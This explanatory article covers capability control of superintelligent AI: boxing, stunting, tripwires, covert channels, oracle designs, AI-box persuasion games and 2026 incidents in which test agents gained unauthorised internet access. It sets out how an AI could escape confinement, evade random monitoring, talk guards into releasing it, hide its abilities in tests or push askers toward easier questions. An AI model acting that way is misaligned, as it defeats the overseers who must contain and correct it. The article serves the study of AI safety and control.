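# Capability control: restricting and testing superintelligent systems

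## What capability control is

Capability control means preventing harm from a very capable AI system by limiting what it is able to do, regardless of its goals. Examples include keeping the system off the internet, running it on slow hardware, and wiring it to a switch that cuts the power when something looks wrong. The idea developed in discussions of superintelligence, the usual name for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all areas of thought. People who take that prospect seriously often argue, as Daniel Dewey did in an extract that Conn (2015) published, that physics and computational complexity limit intelligence, but that human brains, and even whole societies of them, are probably far below that limit.

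As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence. The strongest AI systems are superhuman at some tasks but not all. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, reports that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology lab protocols. It also reports a persistent gap between AI systems' scores on standard tests and the real work they do reliably.

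Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a large neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In pretraining, the first and often the most expensive stage of building one, developers run the network on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Most of the information stored in the model comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, or on ratings of the model's own answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. An AI agent is a system that makes plans and carries them out over many steps with little human supervision. Today's agents are usually language models with access to tools such as a browser or an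 email account.

Training produces such a system's knowledge and tendencies together, in the same set of numbers. Developers do not enter its goals directly, and they cannot simply read its knowledge or tendencies from those numbers. What a system "wants" therefore means whatever steers its choices, and implies nothing about feelings.

### Bostrom's division

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal appoints an agent who has interests of their own. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who sends someone else to look at houses and cannot tell how many that person visited. An AI project has two such problems. Its sponsor has to keep the engineers loyal through background checks, audits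 and ordinary management. The engineers then have to make sure that the system they are building will not harm the project's interests. Bostrom calls this second problem the control problem, and he thinks it needs new techniques.

Bostrom argues that the old techniques fail because they rely on trials. Engineers normally test a product in the laboratory, release it gradually and stop if trouble appears. A system that can plan strategically might behave well only while doing so helps it get released. Bostrom concludes that some other method must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because a system with a decisive advantage over everyone else would not let people add one later.

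He sorts the candidates into two classes. Motivation selection means preventing harm by shaping what a system wants to do, for instance by writing down rules for it or by giving it modest goals. Capability control works on what the system can do, and Bostrom puts four methods under it:

- Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through chosen channels, whether by physical and network isolation or by limits on the information that leaves.
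- Incentive methods put the system in surroundings where cooperation serves its goals better than harmful behaviour does.
- Stunting deliberately limits the system's knowledge, computing power or skills.
- Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly hidden from the system, that trigger a shutdown when they detect signs of danger.

### Cases that strain the division

It can be hard to tell which side of this distinction a particular safeguard falls on. One test, suggested by the phrase "whatever it wants", is to suppose that the system's goals are as bad as they could be, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the safeguard would still work. The safeguard is capability control if it would, and otherwise it depends on the system's motivation.

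Developers can fine-tune an agent to stop work without resistance whenever an operator presses a button. The button and its circuit limit what the agent can do, but the training shapes its goals, so the training is motivation selection. If the agent had the worst possible goals instead, it would no longer accept shutdown, and the button would work only if the agent could not stop anyone from pressing it. A developer who lists "shutdown" as a restriction may therefore have no restriction if only the agent's goals keep it from tampering with the wiring. Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. A model fine-tuned to refuse questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge, while a model whose developers kept that material out of pretraining may never have had it. A user who gets no answer cannot easily tell which kind of model refused.

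A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to gather resources for next week. Bostrom calls this "domesticity" and classifies it as motivation selection. The test gives the same result, because the restriction lies in the system's goals. But his own example shows that the difference from capability control can be slight. He describes an oracle, a system that acts only by answering questions, which receives one question, answers it and terminates. It may use no more than a fixed number of computational steps. If the oracle aims to respect that limit, the limit is motivation selection. If the hardware halts after the last permitted step regardless of what the oracle aims to do, it is capability control. A design document could describe either arrangement in the same words, but only the hardware limit would still hold if the oracle's goals were wrong.

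A system may also have a skill but lack the means to use it. Suppose it knows how to break into a bank's computers but has no network connection. Bostrom counts this as capability control, because boxing limits what the system can do. Somebody who measures capability by testing skills would call the same system fully capable. The everyday word "can" has the same ambiguity, since a pianist in a house without a piano has the skill to play but not the means. The distinction matters in practice because plugging in a cable could restore the system's connection, whereas moving a system to another computer would not give it a skill it lacks.

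Incentives fit the category worst. Danaher finds their place in the list confusing because they seem to overlap with motivation selection. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, a participant suggested treating incentives as a separate kind of intervention, which leaves the agent's goals and reasoning alone but changes the world so that different actions achieve those goals. That seems right. Incentives can leave a system's goals untouched, but they fail the worst-goals test because a reward restrains only a system that values it.

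### Option control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the line differently in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), and his version handles the last two cases better. He contrasts control over a system's motivations with control over its options, which he treats as the product of its capabilities and its environment. The would-be bank robber without a network connection is then no longer a puzzle, because its capabilities are intact but its environment blocks their use.

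Behind this stands a simple picture of choice. A system "goes rogue" when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option by its own lights. In a stripped-down version, let *p* be the chance that a rogue attempt succeeds, *S* the value the system puts on success, *F* the value it puts on failure and *N* the value it puts on continuing to cooperate. With *S* greater than *F*, the system goes rogue when

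*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, that is, when *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *N* is 60. The system then rebels only if its chance of success exceeds 60%. Tighter restrictions that cut this chance from 80% to 40% would stop it from rebelling, even though it would still have a substantial chance of escaping. Offering it a better deal for cooperating, so that *N* rises to 90, would also stop it, without any new restrictions. Carlsmith calls the first approach "restricting rogue options" and the second "other incentive shaping". Both count as option control because neither changes the system's values. Real systems may not contain such neat numbers, but the example shows why Carlsmith thinks an imperfect barrier can still matter to a system that weighs its chances.

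He further divides the environment into the local environment, where developers mean the system to run, such as a company's own servers, and the broader environment, which is the rest of the world, including how well governments would respond to an escape. A second distinction, between oversight and static hardening, applies to both. Oversight means noticing bad behaviour and responding to it, as guards do in a prison, while static hardening is like the prison's bars.

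Developers who want a full superintelligence cannot rely on making it weak, because a system that is no better than people at some important kinds of thinking is, by definition, not a superintelligence. How much better than people it is at hacking, for example, still matters, but developers have to rely mainly on restricting its environment. Carlsmith sees one central obstacle to this, which he calls superhuman strategies. Some plans for seizing power might be ones that no human would have thought of, so nobody could design restrictions against them in advance. Others might be ones that no human would recognise while they were under way, so monitoring would miss them.

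Even guards who recognised every bad action they saw would miss the ones they didn't check. If they check one action in a thousand at random and an escape takes five actions, the chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If the escape takes a thousand actions, they have about a 63% chance of checking at least one, but this helps only if they can respond before the last one. Carlsmith concludes that blocking a superintelligence's options would probably take superhuman help, ideally built up from weaker systems that people have good reason to trust.

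### A supplement, and a way to buy time

Bostrom also does not rely on restriction alone. He would treat physical confinement as "icing on the cake", and he recommends stunting and tripwires mainly as auxiliary measures during development. One reason is that restrictions make a system less useful. A completely isolated system is useless because it has no effect on the world, and every channel that makes it useful is also one through which it might do harm. Similarly, a system stunted too little may work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is ordinary software, and some other project builds the dangerous version slightly later. His other reason is that humans design the tripwires, and he doubts that anyone could be confident that a superintelligence would not find a way around them. A system that did not want to cause harm would not have to be outwitted. *Superintelligence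 20*, a later instalment of the reading group's notes, summarises his view that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will at some point want to select the motivations of AI systems.

Physical confinement is still easy to implement, combines with most other methods and works on systems whose designers never thought about safety. Bostrom also thinks it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. He likes combining it with domesticity, so that the system would not choose to leave even if it could. How much this adds depends on whether the two safeguards fail independently. If they do, and each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. The second safeguard adds much less if a single cause, such as a system far more capable than its builders realised, tends to break both.

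A stronger defence of capability control is that people may need it only as a temporary measure. Grace suggests that a restricted system might be almost as useful as a friendly one if people dealt with it in the right way, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation. She offers this as a reply to the more pessimistic view that boxing, stunting and tripwires resemble a slowdown of AI research, because they stall a superintelligence without making it safe to use in full. Bostrom concedes part of this. He writes that stunting could regulate how fast an intermediate system gains ability, so that its builders can test it at several levels short of superintelligence. Carlsmith sees this as the main use of option control, which he considers most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. Their labour could help to solve the harder problem. By the time anyone builds a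 full superintelligence, he thinks a mature science of motivation control will probably be necessary as well.

The defence is a good one, but the time gained through capability control lasts only until a less careful group finishes its own system. A political scientist in the reading group's discussion complained that the other participants kept writing "we", as if there would be a single builder, when the real world has rival states and even rival agencies within one state. A developer can study a system under restriction only until a competitor catches up, which might take two years or one month.

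### Three tasks

Gaining time to study a superintelligent system safely requires restricting the system, testing whether the restriction works, and justifying trust in the test. For example, a developer might try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Testers would then question the model and perhaps try to retrain the knowledge back in. If the model failed their questions, the developer would still have to explain why this shows ignorance rather than poor questioning or a model hiding what it knows. Mathematical proof can provide only part of that justification, because a theorem shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safely contained.

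All three tasks appear in the Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced around a meeting in May 2026. The contributors included academics and staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. The Singapore Consensus uses "control" more narrowly than Bostrom does, to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening when necessary, so it places much of what he would call capability control under system development.

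On restriction, they argue that a system is hardest to control when it combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and they want research on limiting each. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor highly intelligent. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable at that one task but takes no actions by itself. Running agents in closed-off environments can limit their autonomy. Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data can limit generality, and so can suppressing what a model has already learned, though they concede that suppression is still hard to make robust. Limiting intelligence mostly means using a system no more intelligent than the task requires.

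The contributors treat testing as more urgent. They call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its abilities. They write that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that a model could behave worse than anything testers have found.

The third task is the least developed. The contributors want better safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a stated use) and secure access to the models for independent outsiders. They also want research on scalable oversight, in which weaker judges supervise a stronger system's work, but they warn that leading proposals might not extend to superhuman systems. Developers have begun to hand part of the checking to other AI systems, but nobody has yet verified that those systems are trustworthy either.

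## Confinement: cutting a system off from the world

Confinement, which Bostrom calls boxing, began as a problem in computer security. Computer scientists were working on it by the early 1970s, when people shared large computers and often ran programs that strangers had written.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, such as an income tax calculator, on private data. The program might pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never find out, whereas a program that did its job badly would at least leave wrong answers as evidence for a complaint. Lampson wanted a way to run any program, however malicious its author, without letting it leak the data.

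The program could leak data in many ways. It could keep the data until its owner next uses it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or encode them in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It could also vary the machine's speed slightly while a second program measures the changes. Lampson calls this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all. Later writers often use the term more broadly to include misuse of shared storage.

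A covert channel can be very noisy and still work. Suppose the program sends a thousand signals a second, each a 0 or a 1, and the listener reads each one correctly only 51% of the time. The channel's capacity is 1 − *H*(0.49) bits per signal, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that the noise creates. This is about 0.0003 bits, which adds up to about 25,000 bits over a day, or roughly 500 words of plain text.

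Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program never calls any other program. This would work, but he considers it impractical because even reading a file involves the supervisor, the program that runs the machine. His weaker rule is that anything a confined program calls must be either confined or trustworthy. The supervisor has to be trustworthy, so somebody must list every path through which it could leak information and block each one. Lampson doubts that any rigorous method could find all these paths in a system of even moderate complexity.

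To close the covert channels, he proposed that the customer decide in advance how the program's activity should look from outside. The supervisor would then enforce that pattern, for instance by slowing the program down. Because this can take a lot of resources, he also suggested a less demanding option of tolerating some leakage and limiting how much information the channels can carry.

### The leakproof box

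In Lampson's problem, the malicious program's owner is waiting outside and knows how to decode its signals. A confined AI system may have no such accomplice, and small changes in a machine's speed are useless to it unless someone, or perhaps another copy of the system, is trying to read them. On the other hand, Lampson's customer could read the program's answers without worrying, since they were the reason for running it, whereas a superintelligence's answers may be its most dangerous output.

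In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people build and study advanced systems inside simulated worlds. In his ideal version, the "leakproof" singularity, nothing from the simulation reaches our world, and no information about our world reaches the simulation, because a system that knew about its makers could try to manipulate them. Chalmers concluded that a perfect seal is impossible or at least pointless, because anyone who looks at the simulated world lets information out, and that information can affect what the observer does next. He still considered a virtual world a sensible place to start, since people could watch a system there before giving it more contact with our world. Today's language models don't meet his condition that no information about our world gets in, because developers train them on an enormous amount of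 human writing.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, combined this idea with Lampson's in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). His secure box prevents the system from exchanging information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge have authorised the exchange. This standard is more attainable than Chalmers's because it allows some communication. Yampolskiy proposed several levels of communication and favoured restricting the system to very narrow answers.

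In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy discuss how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at about the human level or above, during testing. They wanted a container in which researchers could test such a system safely and reliably without knowing its motives or abilities. Reliable testing requires more than keeping the system inside, because a contained system could still tamper with its test results. They also wanted the container to be convenient, because researchers tend to work around security that gets in their way.

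### Why a useful box must leak

The general argument against boxes has three premises:

1. A box is useful only if something comes out of it.
2. Whatever comes out reaches people, or machines that act on it.
3. A mind far superior to ours can shape its output so that those people or machines do what it wants.

If all three are true, any useful box gives a superintelligence a way to act on the world. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known illustration in a 1993 essay. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, after some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would find "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that speed, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next note while a master spends one minute reading the last one.

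A useful box needs some output, but the amount matters. Suppose a system takes up a terabyte and its only channel carries 1,000 bytes a second. The system would need about 32 years to copy itself out, so Lampson's idea of limiting capacity works well against that kind of escape. It works badly against advice, because a 300-word paragraph would pass through the same channel in about two seconds, and blocking it would mean cutting the output to a few bits.

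A system's output can also go to a program that can't be persuaded, instead of to a person. A proof checker, for example, tests each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. If it reports only whether the proof is valid, people learn that a theorem is true without reading what the system wrote. This works well for mathematics, provided that the checker has no faults for the system to exploit, but few other tasks have such a checker. Someone who asks for a business plan or a new drug has to read the answer and decide whether to act on it.

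The claim that a superior mind could steer its readers is the most doubtful of the three. Vinge's prisoner has plenty of time but very little information. If the masters answer one question a day, the prisoner waits about 2,700 subjective years for each reply and can hardly learn by trial and error what works on them. Vinge did not think speed was enough, and asked in the same essay whether a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight after a thousand years. A superintelligence would also have better judgement than its guards, and a system trained on human writing would know a lot about people before its first conversation. None of this shows that it could make any guard do whatever it wanted. The guards could also set up the box so that nobody can open it alone.

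The first two premises therefore establish only that information leaves the box. Whether the system can use that information to get what it wants depends on how persuasive it is and how many chances it gets. If one conversation in 10,000 ends with a guard making a disastrous mistake, researchers who hold ten conversations may reasonably feel safe, but a service that holds 20,000 a day has about an 86% chance of such a mistake on the first day.

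### Evidence about persuasion

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began using role-plays to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI, and a volunteer who thought no AI could do this played the guard. They exchanged text messages for at least two hours. The volunteer could end the game by agreeing to release the AI, but would receive a small sum for refusing. Yudkowsky was not allowed to offer real money for his release. The first two volunteers both let him out. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, won one and lost two, and then stopped.

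This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky and the volunteers kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether his arguments would persuade a real guard or work only in a game. The volunteers had chosen to take part, and nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. Three wins in five games are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The games do count against certainty that no guard would ever give in, since an ordinary human won some of them with text alone.

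Much better evidence about persuasion in general comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

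The human persuaders included debaters and the best laypeople from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

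| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

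Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, so a guard may not be able to stay safe by sticking to the facts.

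Unlike guards, though, these participants had not been told to resist, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Moving average opinion by 13 points falls far short of getting a trained employee to break the job's one rule. But averages can hide large changes. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

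When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring for elections, but it matters little for confinement because a guard has to give in only once and may do so during the conversation.

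The tie is more encouraging because it suggests that limiting the length and speed of a system's messages could take a real advantage away from today's models, much as Lampson's limit on capacity would. These limits might not restrain a superintelligence, though. The AI in the experiment won by saying more, and a much more capable system might win by choosing its 50 words better. The delays also tested only the effect of slow replies, so they don't show what a system could do with two years to think about each one.

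### Confinement in 2026

During 2026, AI agents acted outside their test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The incidents show how hard it is to confine systems much weaker than a superintelligence, but they are little evidence of whether a guard could resist one.

CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI said no system had escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which testers run untrusted software. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. The agents had the connection because the testers thought the test needed it. An ordinary laboratory thus illustrated the first premise of the argument about leaky boxes, since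 usefulness required an opening and the agents did unwanted things through it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, in response to its July incident, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research projects where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident alone. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good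 at cyberattacks.

The main technical remedy was isolation in layers. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for model-written code, separated riskier work from the internet, and designed the network so that one compromised component could not open a route out by itself. It also removed potentially vulnerable services shared between projects and reduced the permissions that programs held all the time. Removing shared services fits Lampson's rule that any service a confined program can call must itself be confined or trustworthy, since removing a service is easier than proving it trustworthy.

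OpenAI says these measures required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many projects involving Astra were waiting to move to the new environments. Monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Babcock and his co-authors had worried that researchers would avoid an inconvenient container, and a company in a race has an obvious temptation to do so, but OpenAI does at least seem to have accepted the delay.

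The first round of repairs was not enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that another agent gained unauthorised internet access on September 20, about a month after the company announced its improvements. OpenAI attributed this to a gap in its network restrictions and again stopped training its most advanced models while it closed the gap and attacked its own defences to look for others. The two failures in a few months support Lampson's warning about lists of channels, though they don't show that confinement is hopeless. Before the second failure, capable engineers with a strong reason to be thorough had just gone through their systems and missed something.

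*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company decided to stop letting its frontier models, the most advanced ones, use the internet during training. This is blunter than another round of filters but seems better, because a filter has to anticipate each misuse of a connection, while removing the connection prevents many misuses that nobody has thought of. It still falls short of Lampson's total isolation, since staff have to get results out of the machines and the machines have to run on something.

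AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how the institute designs its tests and their environments. Several AISI teams did the work, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

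Governments have begun to turn such lessons into general advice. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access. It recommends narrow permissions, passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsals of emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards inside the model. An instruction to stay within the test environment works only if the system is inclined to obey it, so the instruction alone is not capability control.

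The timing of these incidents also matters. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks are now emerging during development. This is earlier than in the common picture of AI safety, where the developer finishes a model, tests it and then decides whether to release it. A developer who waits until the model is finished to set up confinement may be too late.

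### What an isolated test cannot show

AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, explaining that this gave them the same tools a real attacker would have. A criminal who uses an AI system to break into a company can look up manuals, download software and read about the target. If testers remove all of that access, the system is easier to contain but the test is less like the real threat.

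Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks on an isolated network and would complete 50% with internet access. Testers who see only the first number will underestimate how much the model could help a criminal. They can also overestimate the model if the isolated network has no defenders and only a few machines, because a model that succeeds there may fail against a real company with a security team.

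How much testers lose by isolating a model depends on what they want to find out. To learn whether it can spot a flaw in a particular program, they can give it the program on a disconnected machine and lose almost nothing. To learn whether it could carry out an attack from start to finish against a well-defended organisation, they need substitutes for the organisation and the internet, such as simulated companies, stored copies of websites or access to a short list of permitted addresses. Simulations contain only what someone thought to put in them, stored pages go out of date and don't respond as live ones do, and every permitted address is another channel to check. Building a good imitation also takes time that testers may not have before a release.

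An imitation creates another problem if the system recognises it. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI could not determine whether its agents knew they were acting in the real world or thought they were still in a fictional scenario. An agent that has seen many artificial networks might reasonably mistake a real one for another exercise. That mistake harms nobody outside if the network is isolated, but on an open network it can harm real people. For the most dangerous tests, it therefore seems right to isolate the system first, accept less informative results, and add realism only as fast as testers can build it within the isolated network.

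## Limiting what a system may answer

A boxed system must produce some output to be useful, and several writers on superintelligence have suggested limiting that output to answers. Such a system is called an oracle, and its builders can restrict it further by limiting the length or form of its answers.

### Oracles, agents and tools

Suppose a traveller wants to reach an airport. A route planner, an ordinary software tool, uses a fixed procedure to find the shortest path on a map. An oracle would take any question, including whether the traveller should fly at all, and reply in words, while an agent might book the taxi.

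The distinction between an oracle and an agent is not sharp. As *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recounts, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts through effectors. An oracle arguably meets this definition because it reads questions and writes answers that change what people do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly treats a question-answering system in a persistent environment as an agent whose actions are text.

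*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful distinction, dividing agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. An oracle has few affordances, but it may be extremely intelligent and may have goals about the outside world. A route planner has no such goals, because its procedure compares distances and takes no account of what the driver will do next. Calling an oracle "just a tool" assumes that it has no such goals either, which its builders would have to establish separately.

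### The case for oracles, and its authors' doubts

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Giving a superintelligence safe goals had proved harder than expected, and an oracle looked like a narrower problem because its builders have only one channel to guard and a person can always decline to act on an answer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly constrained answers rather than a general-purpose agent.

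None of these writers thought that this restriction would make the system safe by itself. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous. Even an oracle that aims only to answer correctly has a reason to seek more computing power, which would improve its answers, and easier questions. If it now gets 70% of questions right, it could get 100% by getting people to ask it only simple sums. Russell likewise worried that an oracle would try to escape to gain resources and control what people ask it.

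A perfectly obedient oracle raises a different problem, because it gives power to whoever has access to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers a defender who asks for help defending against an attacker and learns enough to sabotage the attacker instead. An oracle that helped only defenders would have to identify which side deserved help at each moment. That requires solving at least part of the problem of giving it good values, which the oracle was supposed to let people postpone.

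### Counting the bits

The simplest restriction limits how much an oracle may write. Its output can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as a yes-or-no answer. Two such answers allow four possible sequences, and each further answer doubles the number, so an oracle that gives 30 answers picks one message from 2³⁰, or about a billion.

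A limit on each answer is much weaker than a limit on the total. Suppose a chemist wants a new catalyst from an oracle that may reply only yes or no. The chemist asks whether the catalyst should contain a metal, then whether the metal should be iron, and so on. After 30 questions, the chemist has a recipe that the oracle chose from about a billion. A limit of ten answers in total would have left the oracle only 1,024 to choose from. The limit must also cover all users combined. If a million users each receive one bit a day, the oracle gives out a million bits a day, and it may be able to count on some users sharing their answers with each other.

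It is easy to underestimate how much information an oracle's replies can carry. A yes-or-no oracle that may also decline to answer has three possible replies, so 30 replies can convey any one of 3³⁰ messages, about 206 trillion. If it can also choose in which second of a minute to reply, the timing carries almost six more bits per reply, several times as much as the answer itself. This is one of Lampson's covert channels, and his remedy is for people to decide in advance when every reply will appear.

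The number of bits in an oracle's answer measures how much the oracle can choose, which is only loosely related to how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to do serious harm if it decides whether a whole country receives an untested vaccine, while the record of a chess game may be harmless even if it takes thousands of bits. A tight limit works best when people could accept any of the permitted answers.

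### Choosing from a fixed list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracles designed under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping earns it the greatest possible reward, and at least one message it could write would eventually lead to its escape. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would write such a message whatever it was asked.

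Their low-bandwidth oracle cannot write that message, because it has to choose from a list that people drew up in advance. One of their examples is a share tip. People list some companies, and the oracle names the one whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. They act on the tip, watch the market, and then give the oracle a reward of

(*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one it named. In a list of five, the best performer earns 1, the second-best earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0.

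The list of permitted answers removes the oracle's means of escape without changing any goal it has of escaping. It passes the worst-goals test for capability control because an oracle with terrible goals could still only name a company, though that company might be a terrible choice.

It also leaves the oracle an incentive to make its answers come true. If investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names, it can earn the full reward by naming one that would otherwise have come third. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Other questions need an artificial comparison. People who fund only the research project the oracle recommends cannot tell whether another would have done better, so they might also fund a second project at random and reward the oracle for the difference between the two results.

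The design again depends on the oracle's goals, because the oracle must pursue only the reward for its current answer, and the list cannot enforce this. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but together form a dangerous message. If its goals are not what its builders intended, a limit on total output at least keeps the message short.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

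The second design, the counterfactual oracle, may write at length. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the circumstances in which it can earn anything:

1. People ask about something they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle writes a forecast, which nobody reads yet.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast for good. This "erasure" has a small probability, such as 1%.
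4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody reads the answer, so manipulating a reader cannot increase that reward. The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

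The scoring rule has to make honesty the best policy. Let *F* be the true figure, *o* the forecast and −(*F* − *o*)² the reward. The expected penalty is then

E[(*F* − *o*)²] = Var(*F*) + (E[*F*] − *o*)².

The first term is the uncertainty in *F*, which the forecast cannot change as long as nobody reads it. The second term is zero when *o* = E[*F*], so the oracle does best by honestly reporting the value it expects. Only erased forecasts count, so this is the value it expects if its forecast is erased.

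Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, scoring it only on forecasts that stayed hidden. When the forecast was hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of its hidden figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 got a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. An oracle scored on its public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5 for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be accurate, but only because publishing it raised the company's profit by 75%.

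The counterfactual oracle therefore has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but its forecasts are wrong whenever they change the outcome. This is often acceptable. Someone who asks about next year's disasters wants to hear about the flood that will come if nobody builds a dam, even though building the dam will make the forecast false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. People would then never have to discard a real answer, but they would be relying on that model.

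The oracle would still gain from corrupting the scoring system or the source of the true figure. The design also gives useful answers only if people would find out the truth after an erasure anyway. If they ask whether a treatment works and then never test it, there is no result for the oracle to predict. They cannot simply ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

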